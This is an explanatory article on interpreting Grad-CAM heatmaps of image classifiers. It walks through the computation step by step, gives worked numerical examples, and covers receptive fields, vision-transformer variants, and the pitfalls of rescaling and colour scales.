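# How to read a Grad-CAM heatmap of an image classifier

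## What a Grad-CAM heatmap is and how people read it

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for showing which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for a chosen class. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". Grad-CAM produces a heatmap, a coloured layer usually laid half-transparent over the picture. Warm colours (red and orange) mark high values, and cool colours (mostly blue) mark low ones. Researchers who build classifiers for medical scans, crops or satellite images often print a few heatmaps beside their accuracy figures as evidence of how the classifier arrives at its labels.

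The best-known example is a photograph of a dog and a cat. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran it through a standard classifier and requested a heatmap for the class "tiger cat". The warm region covered the cat but not the dog. When they requested a heatmap for "boxer" instead, the warm region moved to the dog. Only the target class, the class whose score the heatmap explains, had changed. The target class need not be the one the network predicts, so a heatmap printed without it is almost impossible to interpret. Guided Backpropagation, an older technique shown in the same figure, picks out much finer detail but gave almost the same image for both classes.

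The colours are a convention. Selvaraju and colleagues printed their heatmaps beside occlusion maps, which show how the score changes when patches of the photograph are covered. In those occlusion maps, blue marks the evidence for the class.

### Inside a convolutional classifier

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights across its input and records how strongly the input at each position matches each grid. Each grid of weights detects one feature and is called a channel, and the values it produces form its feature map. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, while those in later layers respond to larger and more specific structures.

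*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026), for example, describes a small network that classifies greyscale retinal scans of 224 by 224 pixels. Eight convolutional layers, with shrinking steps between them, turn each scan into 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 values. The network then averages each feature map to one number, passes the 256 averages through another layer, and computes four class scores, one for each of three diseases and one for a normal retina.

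A class score, or logit, is the number a network gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. It can be large, small or negative. The softmax function converts the scores by raising the constant e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each probability therefore depends on all the scores, and the probability of "tiger cat" can rise merely because the score for "boxer" fell. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "tiger cat" would not show that change, because the method uses only the "tiger cat" score.

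A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Here, it is how much the class score would rise or fall if one value in a feature map increased slightly. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Grad-CAM uses gradients to give each channel a weight for the target class, adds up the weighted feature maps position by position, and applies a ReLU to the totals, which is one reason blue is ambiguous. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for the cat and the dog. Software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and blends neighbouring cells, so the smooth outline of a warm region comes from the enlargement.

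### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM grew out of a narrower method called class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM was designed for networks that average each feature map to a single number and then compute every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The score in such a network divides exactly among the cells, so each cell's share can be plotted directly on a map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part, although the training labels gave only the class of each image and no positions.

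Many popular classifiers had a different structure. AlexNet and VGG ended in several fully connected layers, where each output draws on all the inputs and is no longer tied to a place in the image. To apply CAM, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with averaging and trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images. In most cases classification became one or two per cent worse. The map also described the altered network, so a user who wanted to understand the original one still had no explanation of it.

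Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients, which are available in any convolutional network whatever layers come after the feature maps. The network therefore doesn't need to be rebuilt or retrained. On a network that already has the structure CAM needs, the two methods agree. The version of VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM got 33.4 per cent of test images wrong on its first guess, against 30.4 per cent for the original network, which Grad-CAM could explain without changes. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) attributes the method's wide use to its ability to work across architectures.

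### The usual reading

Most papers that print Grad-CAM heatmaps include a short key, which tends to equate red with attention. In *BrainFusionNet*, Ahad, Song and Li (2026) classify brain tumours from MRI scans and write that red denotes greater attention to a location and blue less. They then use the heatmaps to explain mistakes. They report that on misclassified scans the network "often focuses on irrelevant or nontumor areas", and that this leads it to return "no tumour" for a scan that shows a glioma or a pituitary tumour. On correctly classified scans, they find that it focuses on relevant features. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps for each outcome.

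In their limitations section, they say that Grad-CAM itself can highlight irrelevant regions because it relies on gradients. If that happened, a warm region outside the tumour is a defect of the heatmap, and the wrong label remains unexplained. The heatmap alone cannot show whether this explanation or the earlier one is right for a given scan.

*PolypVision* (2026), on colon polyps, contains a similar explanation. The network labelled a precancerous polyp as the harmless kind, and the paper pairs this error with a heatmap in which attention is "dispersed over surrounding tissue". It also proposes using such cases to choose which training images to add, so this way of reading heatmaps has practical consequences. A paper can also contradict its own colour key. Sagor, Ahad and colleagues (2025), in *A study on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks, transfer learning, and Mnet model*, tell readers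 that blue regions had less influence on the prediction, but later describe an "occasional focus on irrelevant regions (in blue)".

Sherifi and colleagues are much more guarded in their retinal study. They show eight heatmaps, four from correct predictions and four from errors. The warm regions are compact in the correct cases and stretched out or broken into several pieces in the errors. They describe this as a qualitative observation, since they did not measure where the warm regions lay. They also point out that all eight scans show the same disease, because the test images were in order of class and the sample came from the first ten batches. Eight examples from one class can illustrate a pattern but cannot establish one for 10,933 test images in four classes, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

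### Three meanings of "attention"

Part of the trouble comes from the word "attention", which has at least three meanings in this literature. In everyday use, it suggests gaze. A person looks at one part of a picture at a time and may miss the parts they never look at, and an eye tracker can record where they look. By contrast, a convolutional layer applies every filter at every position on every run, including in the corners that later appear blue. "The classifier looked here" is therefore a figure of speech, and "it ignored this" is more likely to mislead, because the network did process the region.

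In a transformer, a type of network common in language and image models, attention is a specific calculation. BrainFusionNet has a transformer branch that cuts the scan into patches. For each patch, an attention layer computes weights that add up to one across the patches, and uses them to mix information from different parts of the scan. The network uses these weights in producing the label, but they aren't specific to any class, because the layer computes them before any class score exists.

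Software computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for one target class. The heatmap is meant for a human reader and has no effect on the prediction. The method does not need attention layers. Selvaraju and colleagues stressed that "even non-attention based models" can pick out the relevant parts of an image.

"Attention" is now so commonly used to mean whatever a heatmap colours red that *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps under the heading "Attention". This loose use is most harmful when the network also contains attention layers. *Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators* (2026) adds an attention module to a network that assesses the skin around surgical pins, then describes Grad-CAM colours as the model's attention under a heading that refers to the module. A reader could easily mistake the red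 areas for the module's own output, and BrainFusionNet could cause the same confusion.

### From a colour to a verdict

Whatever word the key uses, a reader who finds a heatmap reassuring has usually drawn several conclusions in quick succession:

1. This region is red.
2. So it was important to the classifier.
3. So the classifier relied on what is distinctive there.
4. So the classifier is sound.

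Red marks the cells where the Grad-CAM calculation returned a high value compared with the rest of the same heatmap. Concluding that the class score would drop without that region requires separate evidence. A researcher can test this by covering the region and running the classifier again.

Even if the score for "tiger cat" drops when the cat is covered, the network may still have responded to fur and ears, which the other kinds of cat in its list of classes also have. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the heatmap in their own example locates the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation to bring out the stripes.

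Inferring from a heatmap that the classifier is sound is an even bigger step. In *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM*, Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues (2026) warn that "high attention does not imply *correct* attention", because a network may respond to something irrelevant that happens to separate the classes in the training data. Such a shortcut fails when conditions change. They therefore treat a heatmap as evidence of plausibility, meaning that it marks what a person would expect, and not as clinical proof. They report warm regions on the forehead, cheeks and chin, where acne tends to occur, but those areas make up much of a face, so a network that grades acne for the wrong reasons could produce the same heatmap.

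Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) automated the whole sequence in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. A second AI model, which handles both images and text, receives a heatmap and the classifier's label and grades how well they match from 0 to 5. In one version, this model is told that warm colours show where the classifier focuses most and that cool colours mean "little to no attention". In the version the researchers prefer, the software blacks out the cool regions. When the label is correct, a high grade counts as "a strong understanding of the image" and a low grade as a misunderstanding of what the object looks like.

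The experiment tested this on 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some of which had been trained on cat pictures with a red dot in the corner. For the classifiers trained with the dot, the verdict was "misunderstood" on an average of 47.1 per cent of images, so the grades partly reflected the planted shortcut. For the ordinary classifiers, the figure was 28.7 per cent, although they had labelled every image in the sample correctly. Either those classifiers had weaknesses that nobody planted, or the steps from colour to verdict go wrong on a sizeable share of images, and the experiment cannot show which.

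## How the map is computed

Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap takes a trained network, an image and nine steps, none of which alters the network:

1. Choose a target class and a convolutional layer.
2. Run the image forward through the network and keep that layer's feature maps.
3. Find the gradient of the class score for every value in every feature map.
4. Average the gradients of each feature map over its positions, which gives one weight per channel.
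5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, position by position.
6. Apply a ReLU, so that negative totals become zero.
7. Rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.
8. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
9. Turn the numbers into colours and lay them over the image.

Short accounts omit many of these steps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes only three, from the gradients to the ReLU. The omitted steps matter because the choice of class and layer determines what the heatmap represents, and the rescaling and enlargement greatly affect how it looks.

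### Choosing a class and a layer

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for each class, so a network with 1,000 classes can have 1,000 heatmaps for one photograph. Papers usually show the heatmap for the predicted class, but someone investigating a mistake may want the heatmaps for both the wrong label and the right one.

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score and not of the probability, and the two generally give different heatmaps. If *p* stands for a probability, *y* for a class score and *A* for any one value in a feature map, the gradient of the probability of class *c* is

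$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A}\right)$$

The bracket contains the gradient of the target class's score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores. When the network is almost certain of the target class, these two terms nearly cancel, leaving little to plot. Using the gradient of the class score alone avoids both the mixing of classes and the cancellation.

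Grad-CAM heatmaps are usually computed at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that this layer is the best compromise, because later convolutional layers respond to more meaningful structures, such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after them lose information about position. When they computed the "tiger cat" heatmap at earlier and earlier layers of VGG-16, the warm region fitted the cat less and less well. Earlier layers often have finer grids and can give sharper detail, but their channels respond to simpler patterns, and using an earlier layer also affects how much the heatmaps for two classes differ.

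### From gradients to channel weights

The forward run is an ordinary prediction. To find the gradients, the software starts at the output, sets the gradient to 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, and works backwards using the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along each path through the network. It can stop at the chosen layer, so each image needs one forward run and only part of a backward run. An occlusion map is far slower because it needs a new forward run for every position of the covering patch.

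The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels with 14 by 14 values each, so the backward run yields 100,352 gradients. Averaging reduces them to 512 weights. For channel *k* and target class *c*, the weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, $y^c$ is the class score, and *Z* is the number of cells, 196 in this case. A positive weight means the class score would rise if all the values in that feature map rose by the same small amount, and a negative weight means it would fall.

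A single weight per channel means the channel counts equally everywhere in the image. This is exactly right for some networks, but in others the gradient may be positive in one corner and negative in another, and averaging hides the difference. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes a variant that skips the averaging for this reason.

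Selvaraju and colleagues tested several variants of the method on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They located objects by drawing a box around the largest connected group of heatmap cells above 15 per cent of the maximum. An answer counted as an error if the label was wrong or the box fitted the object poorly. The error rate was 59.65 per cent with averaged gradients and 59.96 per cent with the largest gradient in each channel.

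Taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error to 58.19 per cent. However, Selvaraju and colleagues noted that those heatmaps looked slightly worse, and that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test barely measures whether a heatmap can tell classes apart. A heatmap also scores well if it fits the object closely, regardless of what the network used. The results support the averaging step as a way to find objects, but they cannot show which formula best describes the network's calculation.

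### From weights to colours

The weighted feature maps add up to one grid. Before the ReLU it is a signed map, with positive and negative cells, and Grad-CAM keeps the positive part:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

In VGG-16, the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU in the network, so they contain no negative values. A cell in the signed map can therefore be negative only if channels with negative weights are nonzero there.

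Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to show only what raises the class score. They expected negative cells to belong to other classes in the picture. Leaving out the ReLU increased the box error from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Because the ReLU sets negative cells to zero, blue can mean either that a cell lowered the score or that it had no effect.

Next, the software rescales the grid, either by dividing every cell by the largest value or by first subtracting the smallest value and then dividing by the range. Both methods give the same result whenever the ReLU has left at least one cell at zero. In both, the highest cell becomes 1, whatever its original value.

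Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cells, weighted toward the closer ones. Some programs copy the nearest cell instead, which leaves the grid squares visible. Finally, a colour scale assigns blue to values near 0 and red to values near 1.

### Networks in which the cells add up to the score

The signed map has an exact meaning in networks with the structure that CAM requires, which is averaging followed by a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples, so this applies to many widely used classifiers.

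The class score in such a network is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The bracket is the average of feature map *k*. The learned weight $w_k^c$ connects channel *k* to class *c*, and the bias $b^c$ is a constant that the network adds for every image. The order of the additions makes no difference to the total, so the sum over positions can move to the outside:

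$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

The bracketed term is now a single cell's contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the class score. The contributions of all the cells plus the bias equal the class score exactly.

For each cell, CAM plots the sum $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, which is the cell's contribution to the score multiplied by *Z*. In their notation, Zhou and colleagues sum each feature map instead of averaging it. This moves the factor into the weights, so the CAM cells add up to the score. They also set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. If a network keeps its bias, no map can show that part of the score, because it has no position in the image.

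Grad-CAM reaches the same result through gradients. Suppose that one value in feature map *k* rises by a small amount *d*. The average of the feature map rises by *d*/*Z*, and the class score changes by $w_k^c$ times that. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in the channel:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The average of equal numbers is that same number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$, and each cell of the signed map equals that cell's contribution. The bias drops out because a constant has no gradient. All the values are smaller than CAM's by a factor of *Z*, but the rescaling step removes that difference. Selvaraju and colleagues treat the Grad-CAM and CAM weights as equal in their main text and explain in an appendix that they match up to this constant.

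### A worked example with two channels

A toy network small enough to check by hand has a last convolutional layer with two channels and four cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The final weights for the target class are 2 for the first channel and −1 for the second, and the bias is 0. The feature maps average 1.5 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.

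With four cells, the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first channel and −1/4 = −0.25 everywhere in the second. Averaging leaves these values unchanged, so they are the channel weights. The rest of the calculation is done cell by cell.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Signed map | After ReLU | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2 | 2 | 1 |
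| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The signed map adds up to 2 + 0.75 + 0 − 0.75 = 2, which is the class score. The values in the last column no longer add up to the score. That column shows zero for both bottom cells, although the left one contributed nothing and the right one lowered the score by 0.75.

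On a 224-pixel image, each cell would cover a square 112 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation sets the pixels at the exact centre to the average of the four cells, about 0.34. The heatmap would therefore show a middling colour there, although no cell has that value.

A second class uses the same two feature maps with different final weights. If its weights are −1 and 2, its score is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and the channel weights become −0.25 and 0.5. The signed map is then −1 at the top left, 0 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 1.5 at the bottom right, which adds up to the score of 0.5. After the ReLU and the division, only the bottom right cell is warm. The warm region has moved from the top of the image to the bottom right even though the feature maps are the same, much as it moved from the cat to the dog in the photograph from the first Grad-CAM paper.

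When more layers follow, the signed map may no longer add up to the score. Suppose the toy network subtracts 1 from its result for the first class and then applies another ReLU to get the score. The score falls from 2 to 1, but the signed map still adds up to 2. The gradients haven't changed, because a small change in a feature map still changes the score by the same amount. If the extra layer subtracted 3 instead, its ReLU would output zero, small changes would no longer affect the score, and the heatmap would be blank.

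VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps. For such networks, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as "a partial linearization" of everything after the chosen layer. This means approximating the later layers as one linear layer whose weights hold for small changes around this particular image. The heatmap may still highlight the right places, but its cells are not shares of the class score.

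### Grid size and receptive field

On a 224-pixel image, each cell of VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. ResNet-50 shrinks the image once more before its last convolutional layer, so its grid is typically 7 by 7, with cells 32 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 heatmap therefore spreads 49 values over 50,176 pixels. A lesion 20 pixels across can fit inside one cell, so the curved edge of a warm region around it does not indicate the lesion's shape.

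Zhou and colleagues suspected that coarse grids were harming their results. The original GoogLeNet has a 7 by 7 grid, and 60.09 per cent of its answers were wrong when both the label and the box had to be right. They removed some of its later layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, and the error fell to 56.40 per cent, even though the altered network was worse at naming the object. They had also added a convolutional layer and trained the network further, so the finer grid may not account for all of the improvement.

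A cell also depends on much more of the image than the square it colours. Its receptive field is the region of the image whose pixels can affect it. Each layer widens this region, because each position draws on several neighbours in the layer before, and the widening speeds up once the network has started to shrink its feature maps. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width as

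$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

In this formula, $k_l$ is the width of the window that layer *l* slides over its input, and $s_i$ is the step by which the window of layer *i* moves. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers with windows 3 wide and steps of 1, and between them are four shrinking layers with windows 2 wide and steps of 2. The convolutional layers add 180 pixels to the initial 1, and the shrinking layers add 15, so the receptive field of a cell in the last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide.

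A cell near the middle of the grid can therefore respond to about 77 per cent of a 224-pixel image, although its square in the heatmap covers only about 0.5 per cent. In a common version of ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image.

In VGG-16, each cell's receptive field is centred on the middle of the cell's own 16-pixel square, according to the formulas of Araujo, Norris and Sim. The enlarged heatmap puts the cell's value at that same point. The top left cell's field extends 90 pixels beyond the left and top edges of the image, where the network fills in zeros. In networks with several parallel paths, the fields from different paths may have different centres, in which case the cell matches its square less exactly.

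These widths count every pixel that could affect a cell, however weakly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures the strength of the effect by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to each pixel. Pixels in the middle of the receptive field have the most influence because more paths lead from them to the cell.

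The simplest case Luo and colleagues consider is a row of pixels under a stack of layers, each of which adds up pairs of neighbouring values. After four layers, five pixels can affect the output. The middle pixel reaches it along six paths, the pixels beside it along four each, and the pixels at the ends along one each. As layers are added, the path counts approach the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve. Luo and colleagues derived this result for simplified networks without ReLUs, then found nearly the same shape in simulated networks with random weights and ReLUs.

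The effective receptive field is the central area where pixels have more than a negligible influence on a unit's output. In theory, it grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The effective field therefore takes up a shrinking share of the full field as networks get deeper. Simulations came close to this, with a growth exponent of 0.56 against a predicted 0.5. Downsampling widens the effective field, and training can widen it too. The skip connections in ResNets, which carry values past some of the layers, make it narrower.

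Colouring the cell's own square is a reasonable approximation, since the strongest influence tends to come from the area around its centre. However, a warm cell on the grass beside a dog may get its value from the dog, and a heatmap cannot show whether the value came from the dog or the grass.

### Vision transformers

The steps above assume a convolutional layer with feature maps. Vision transformers, introduced in late 2020, have none. A standard model, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. It adds one class token that belongs to no patch. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer with several parallel heads mixes information between tokens, and then a small feedforward network processes each token separately. After the last block, the model computes its class scores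 from the class token alone.

Several sets of numbers inside a block could stand in for feature maps, and each gives the heatmap a different meaning. Tokens hold features of patches, for example, while attention weights show how strongly one token draws on another. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, set out what a user must decide before the formula can run:

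- which block to use, and which of six places within it: the tokens as they enter the attention layer, the attention weights, the output of each head, the tokens as they enter the feedforward network, the output of that network, or the tokens as they leave the block
- whether the channel weights come from the gradients of the class token or from the average gradients of the patch tokens
- whether to combine the heads before or after the ReLU
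- how to return to a grid, usually by dropping the class token and laying out the other 196 in the order of their patches
- which score to take the gradient of

The heatmap can change depending on whether the software adds the heads' weighted values before or after applying the ReLU. For example, if one head gives a patch a value of 3 and another gives it −2, the patch gets 1 when the software adds them first and 3 when it applies the ReLU to each head first.

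Choosing the last layer by habit can also fail, as it does in ViT-B/16. Only the class token goes on to the output after the last attention layer, so the patch tokens can no longer affect the class scores. Their gradients are zero, and a heatmap with weights computed from them is blank. Weights from the class token produce a coloured map, but the patch values it shows had no effect on the score. Software guides therefore recommend using the tokens from before the last attention layer.

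Wall and colleagues compared the alternatives on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that ViT-B/16 had labelled correctly. Combining six places in each block with two kinds of weights, and adding the raw attention weights, gave 13 maps per block, or 156 across the 12 blocks. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost like the reverse of the first group. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last one. The researchers present this as an illustration and do not rank the methods. Even so, the example shows that "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can mean more than one procedure, and that an author could pick the most attractive map without readers noticing.

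Some transformers, such as Swin, have no class token. Swin averages its final tokens and feeds the result to a linear layer, so the derivation for averaging networks also applies, and the contributions of the final tokens and the bias add up to the class score. But a token's position is a weaker guide to where its evidence comes from than a convolutional cell's position, because repeated attention has mixed in information from other parts of the image.

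Few papers explain which procedure they used. In their audit, published in August 2026, Wall and colleagues screened about 550 papers from 2021 onwards and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer. They sorted these by the basis each paper gave for its method.

| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
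| Its own justification, or an earlier transformer method that it says it used | 26 |
| An earlier transformer method, without a statement that it used it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| No source or justification | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own method and 13 adopted one of those methods, with eight choosing the same one. The field therefore has at least 13 distinct versions of Grad-CAM for transformers and no agreed standard. In one of the better-known versions, Chefer, Gur and Wolf used the class token of the last attention layer and described this as the best way they had found.

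The audit covers only papers from certain open-access conference collections and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. It also records only what papers report, not whether their heatmaps are wrong. The choices behind a paper that cites only the original method may have been sensible, but readers can't check them. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a larger system, for example to decide which parts of an image to mask, so an undocumented choice can change the system's output as well as the heatmap.

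## What warm and cool colours mean

A warm cell in a Grad-CAM heatmap has a high value for the target class compared with the other cells in the same heatmap. Because the values are rescaled, a cell at 0.8 has 80 per cent of the highest cell's value. The 0.8 does not mean that the classifier is 80 per cent sure of the class or that the cell supplied 80 per cent of the class score.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, tried to describe the value of a CAM cell in one sentence. Their best attempt defined it as the feature value at that position before averaging and softmax, on a scale from zero to the largest such value in the image. They call this description "hardly communicable even to experts in image recognition systems". They argue that it is hard to explain because the network never uses the rescaled number, which the software creates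 afterwards for the picture.

The two-channel example shows that rescaling can produce identical heatmaps even when one class score is ten times the other. Multiplying every value in both feature maps by 0.1 lowers their averages from 1.5 and 1 to 0.15 and 0.1, so the class score falls from 2 to 0.2. The gradients depend only on the final weights, so the channel weights stay at 0.5 and −0.25. The signed map becomes 0.2, 0.075, 0 and −0.075. After the ReLU and the division by the largest value, the cells are 1, 0.375, 0 and 0, the same as before.

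### Comparing two heatmaps

Each heatmap has its own scale, so equally red regions in two scans do not indicate equal amounts of evidence. A larger warm region does not indicate more evidence either, because its size depends on how far the other cells fall below the highest one. Heatmaps for two classes in one image also have separate scales. In the example, the highest cell is 2 for the first class and 1.5 for the second, but both appear in the deepest red. Even a class that is absent from the photograph gets a red spot if at least one cell of its signed map is positive.

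Selvaraju and colleagues used the information that rescaling discards in a test on a network's top five classes for each photograph. They computed a map for each class and took the class to be absent if the map's largest value before rescaling was below a threshold. Otherwise, the map's highest point had to fall on an object of that class to count as correct. Grad-CAM was right 70.58 per cent of the time, against 60.30 per cent for an older method, c-MWP. These figures combine finding objects with rejecting absent classes, so they don't show how informative the unscaled maximum is by itself. A reader who has only the coloured heatmap cannot apply such a threshold.

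A shared scale restores some of these comparisons. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into the problem with maps for networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains. They recommend dividing every map in a set by the same number, either the largest value in the set or the 99th percentile, which keeps a few extreme values from dimming everything else. If both versions of the two-channel example used a shared maximum of 2, the weaker one would peak at 0.1 and look almost entirely blue.

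*Visual-TCAV* (2024) tests what happens when each map is scaled by its own minimum and maximum instead of a shared scale. Its maps are for concepts, such as a small tag added to a photograph. They are not Grad-CAM maps, but the scaling step is the same. In a test on 200 images with the tag and 200 without it, this scaling substantially increased the apparent activation in the images without the tag.

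Tětková and colleagues expect the values from one method to be comparable across images. For Grad-CAM, this holds exactly in networks where each cell's value is a contribution to the class score. In other networks, the same value in two images may correspond to different amounts of the score. Comparing values between two networks is even harder, because one network's scores may run higher than the other's.

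### Why a cell is blue

Blue marks a cell whose value is low relative to the highest cell, which can happen in several situations. The table uses the channel weights from the example, 0.5 and −0.25, and its highest value of 2.

| What happened in the cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Contribution | Value on the colour scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither channel responded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both channels responded and cancelled out | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
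| The cell lowered the score | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| The cell raised the score slightly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first and third rows are the two bottom cells of the example, which are equally blue. The left cell's responses are already zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Setting the right cell's responses to zero raises the class score from 2 to 2.75.

Strong activity can appear blue. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out that a negative channel weight turns the strongest responses in that feature map into the most negative values. The ReLU then sets those cells to zero unless other channels outweigh the negative values.

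A cool region can also hold most of the evidence for the class. Suppose one cell in a 14 by 14 grid contributes 2 and each of the other 195 contributes 0.1. The heatmap shows a red spot on a deep blue background, but the blue cells together contribute 19.5, almost ten times as much as the red one.

A true zero also doesn't mean that the classifier is insensitive to that part of the image, a point Kim and colleagues make about CAM. In the example, the bottom left cell contributes nothing, but the class score would rise by 0.5 if the first channel responded there with a value of 1. The cell is blue because the channel didn't respond there to this image, and a different image could easily produce a response.

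All this assumes that the software applies the ReLU. Some programs skip it and rescale the signed map from its minimum to its maximum. The lowest cell then becomes the deepest blue whether it is positive or negative, and zero can have any colour. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that when a CAM map had an exceptionally low minimum, this rescaling raised the values of the whole image, and almost all of it counted as part of the object. If the bottom right cell of the example were −10 instead of −0.75, the bottom left cell, which contributes nothing, would get a value of 0.83 and look strongly warm.

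### Recovering the evidence against a class

The simplest way to see negative contributions is to leave out the ReLU and draw the signed map with one colour for positive values and another for negative. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to a software library for explaining neural networks, describes how to do this with a scale that runs from blue (negative) through white to red (positive). The software finds the largest absolute value in the map and uses it as the limit in both directions. Zero is then always white, and equally pale blue and red cells are equally far from zero.

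A two-colour scale is misleading if it isn't centred on zero. In the guide's test image, the values run from −0.5 to 1. Stretching the colours over exactly that range puts white at 0.25, so zero and small positive values turn bluish and the map looks mostly negative. But if the ReLU has already removed the negative values, centring the scale leaves half of it unused.

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a different method, which reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging and changes nothing else. In the example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the cells become −2, −0.75, 0 and 0.75, and only the bottom right cell is above zero after the ReLU. The researchers call such maps counterfactual explanations and say that removing what is in the highlighted region would raise the network's confidence in the target class.

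| Cell | Contribution | Ordinary heatmap | Signed map centred on zero | Negated-gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 1 (full red) | 0 |
| Top right | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 (pale red) | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 (white) | 0 |
| Bottom right | −0.75 | 0 | −0.375 (pale blue) | 1 |

The negated-gradient map shows the negative half of the signed map on its own scale. Beside the ordinary heatmap, it makes a value of −0.75 look as strong as a value of 2. The signed map shows both values on one scale, so it is better for judging how much evidence there was against the class. The negated-gradient map is useful for finding weak negative regions that would be too pale to notice in the signed map.

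Both maps describe the class score, and a negative contribution to the score is not necessarily evidence against the label. Kim and colleagues note that adding the same constant to the values of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the map. Suppose the toy network had a third channel that was 1 in every cell, with a final weight of 4 for both classes. Both scores would rise by 4 and the probabilities would stay the same, but every cell of the signed map would rise by 1. The bottom right cell would go from −0.75 to 0.25 and so count in favour of the class.

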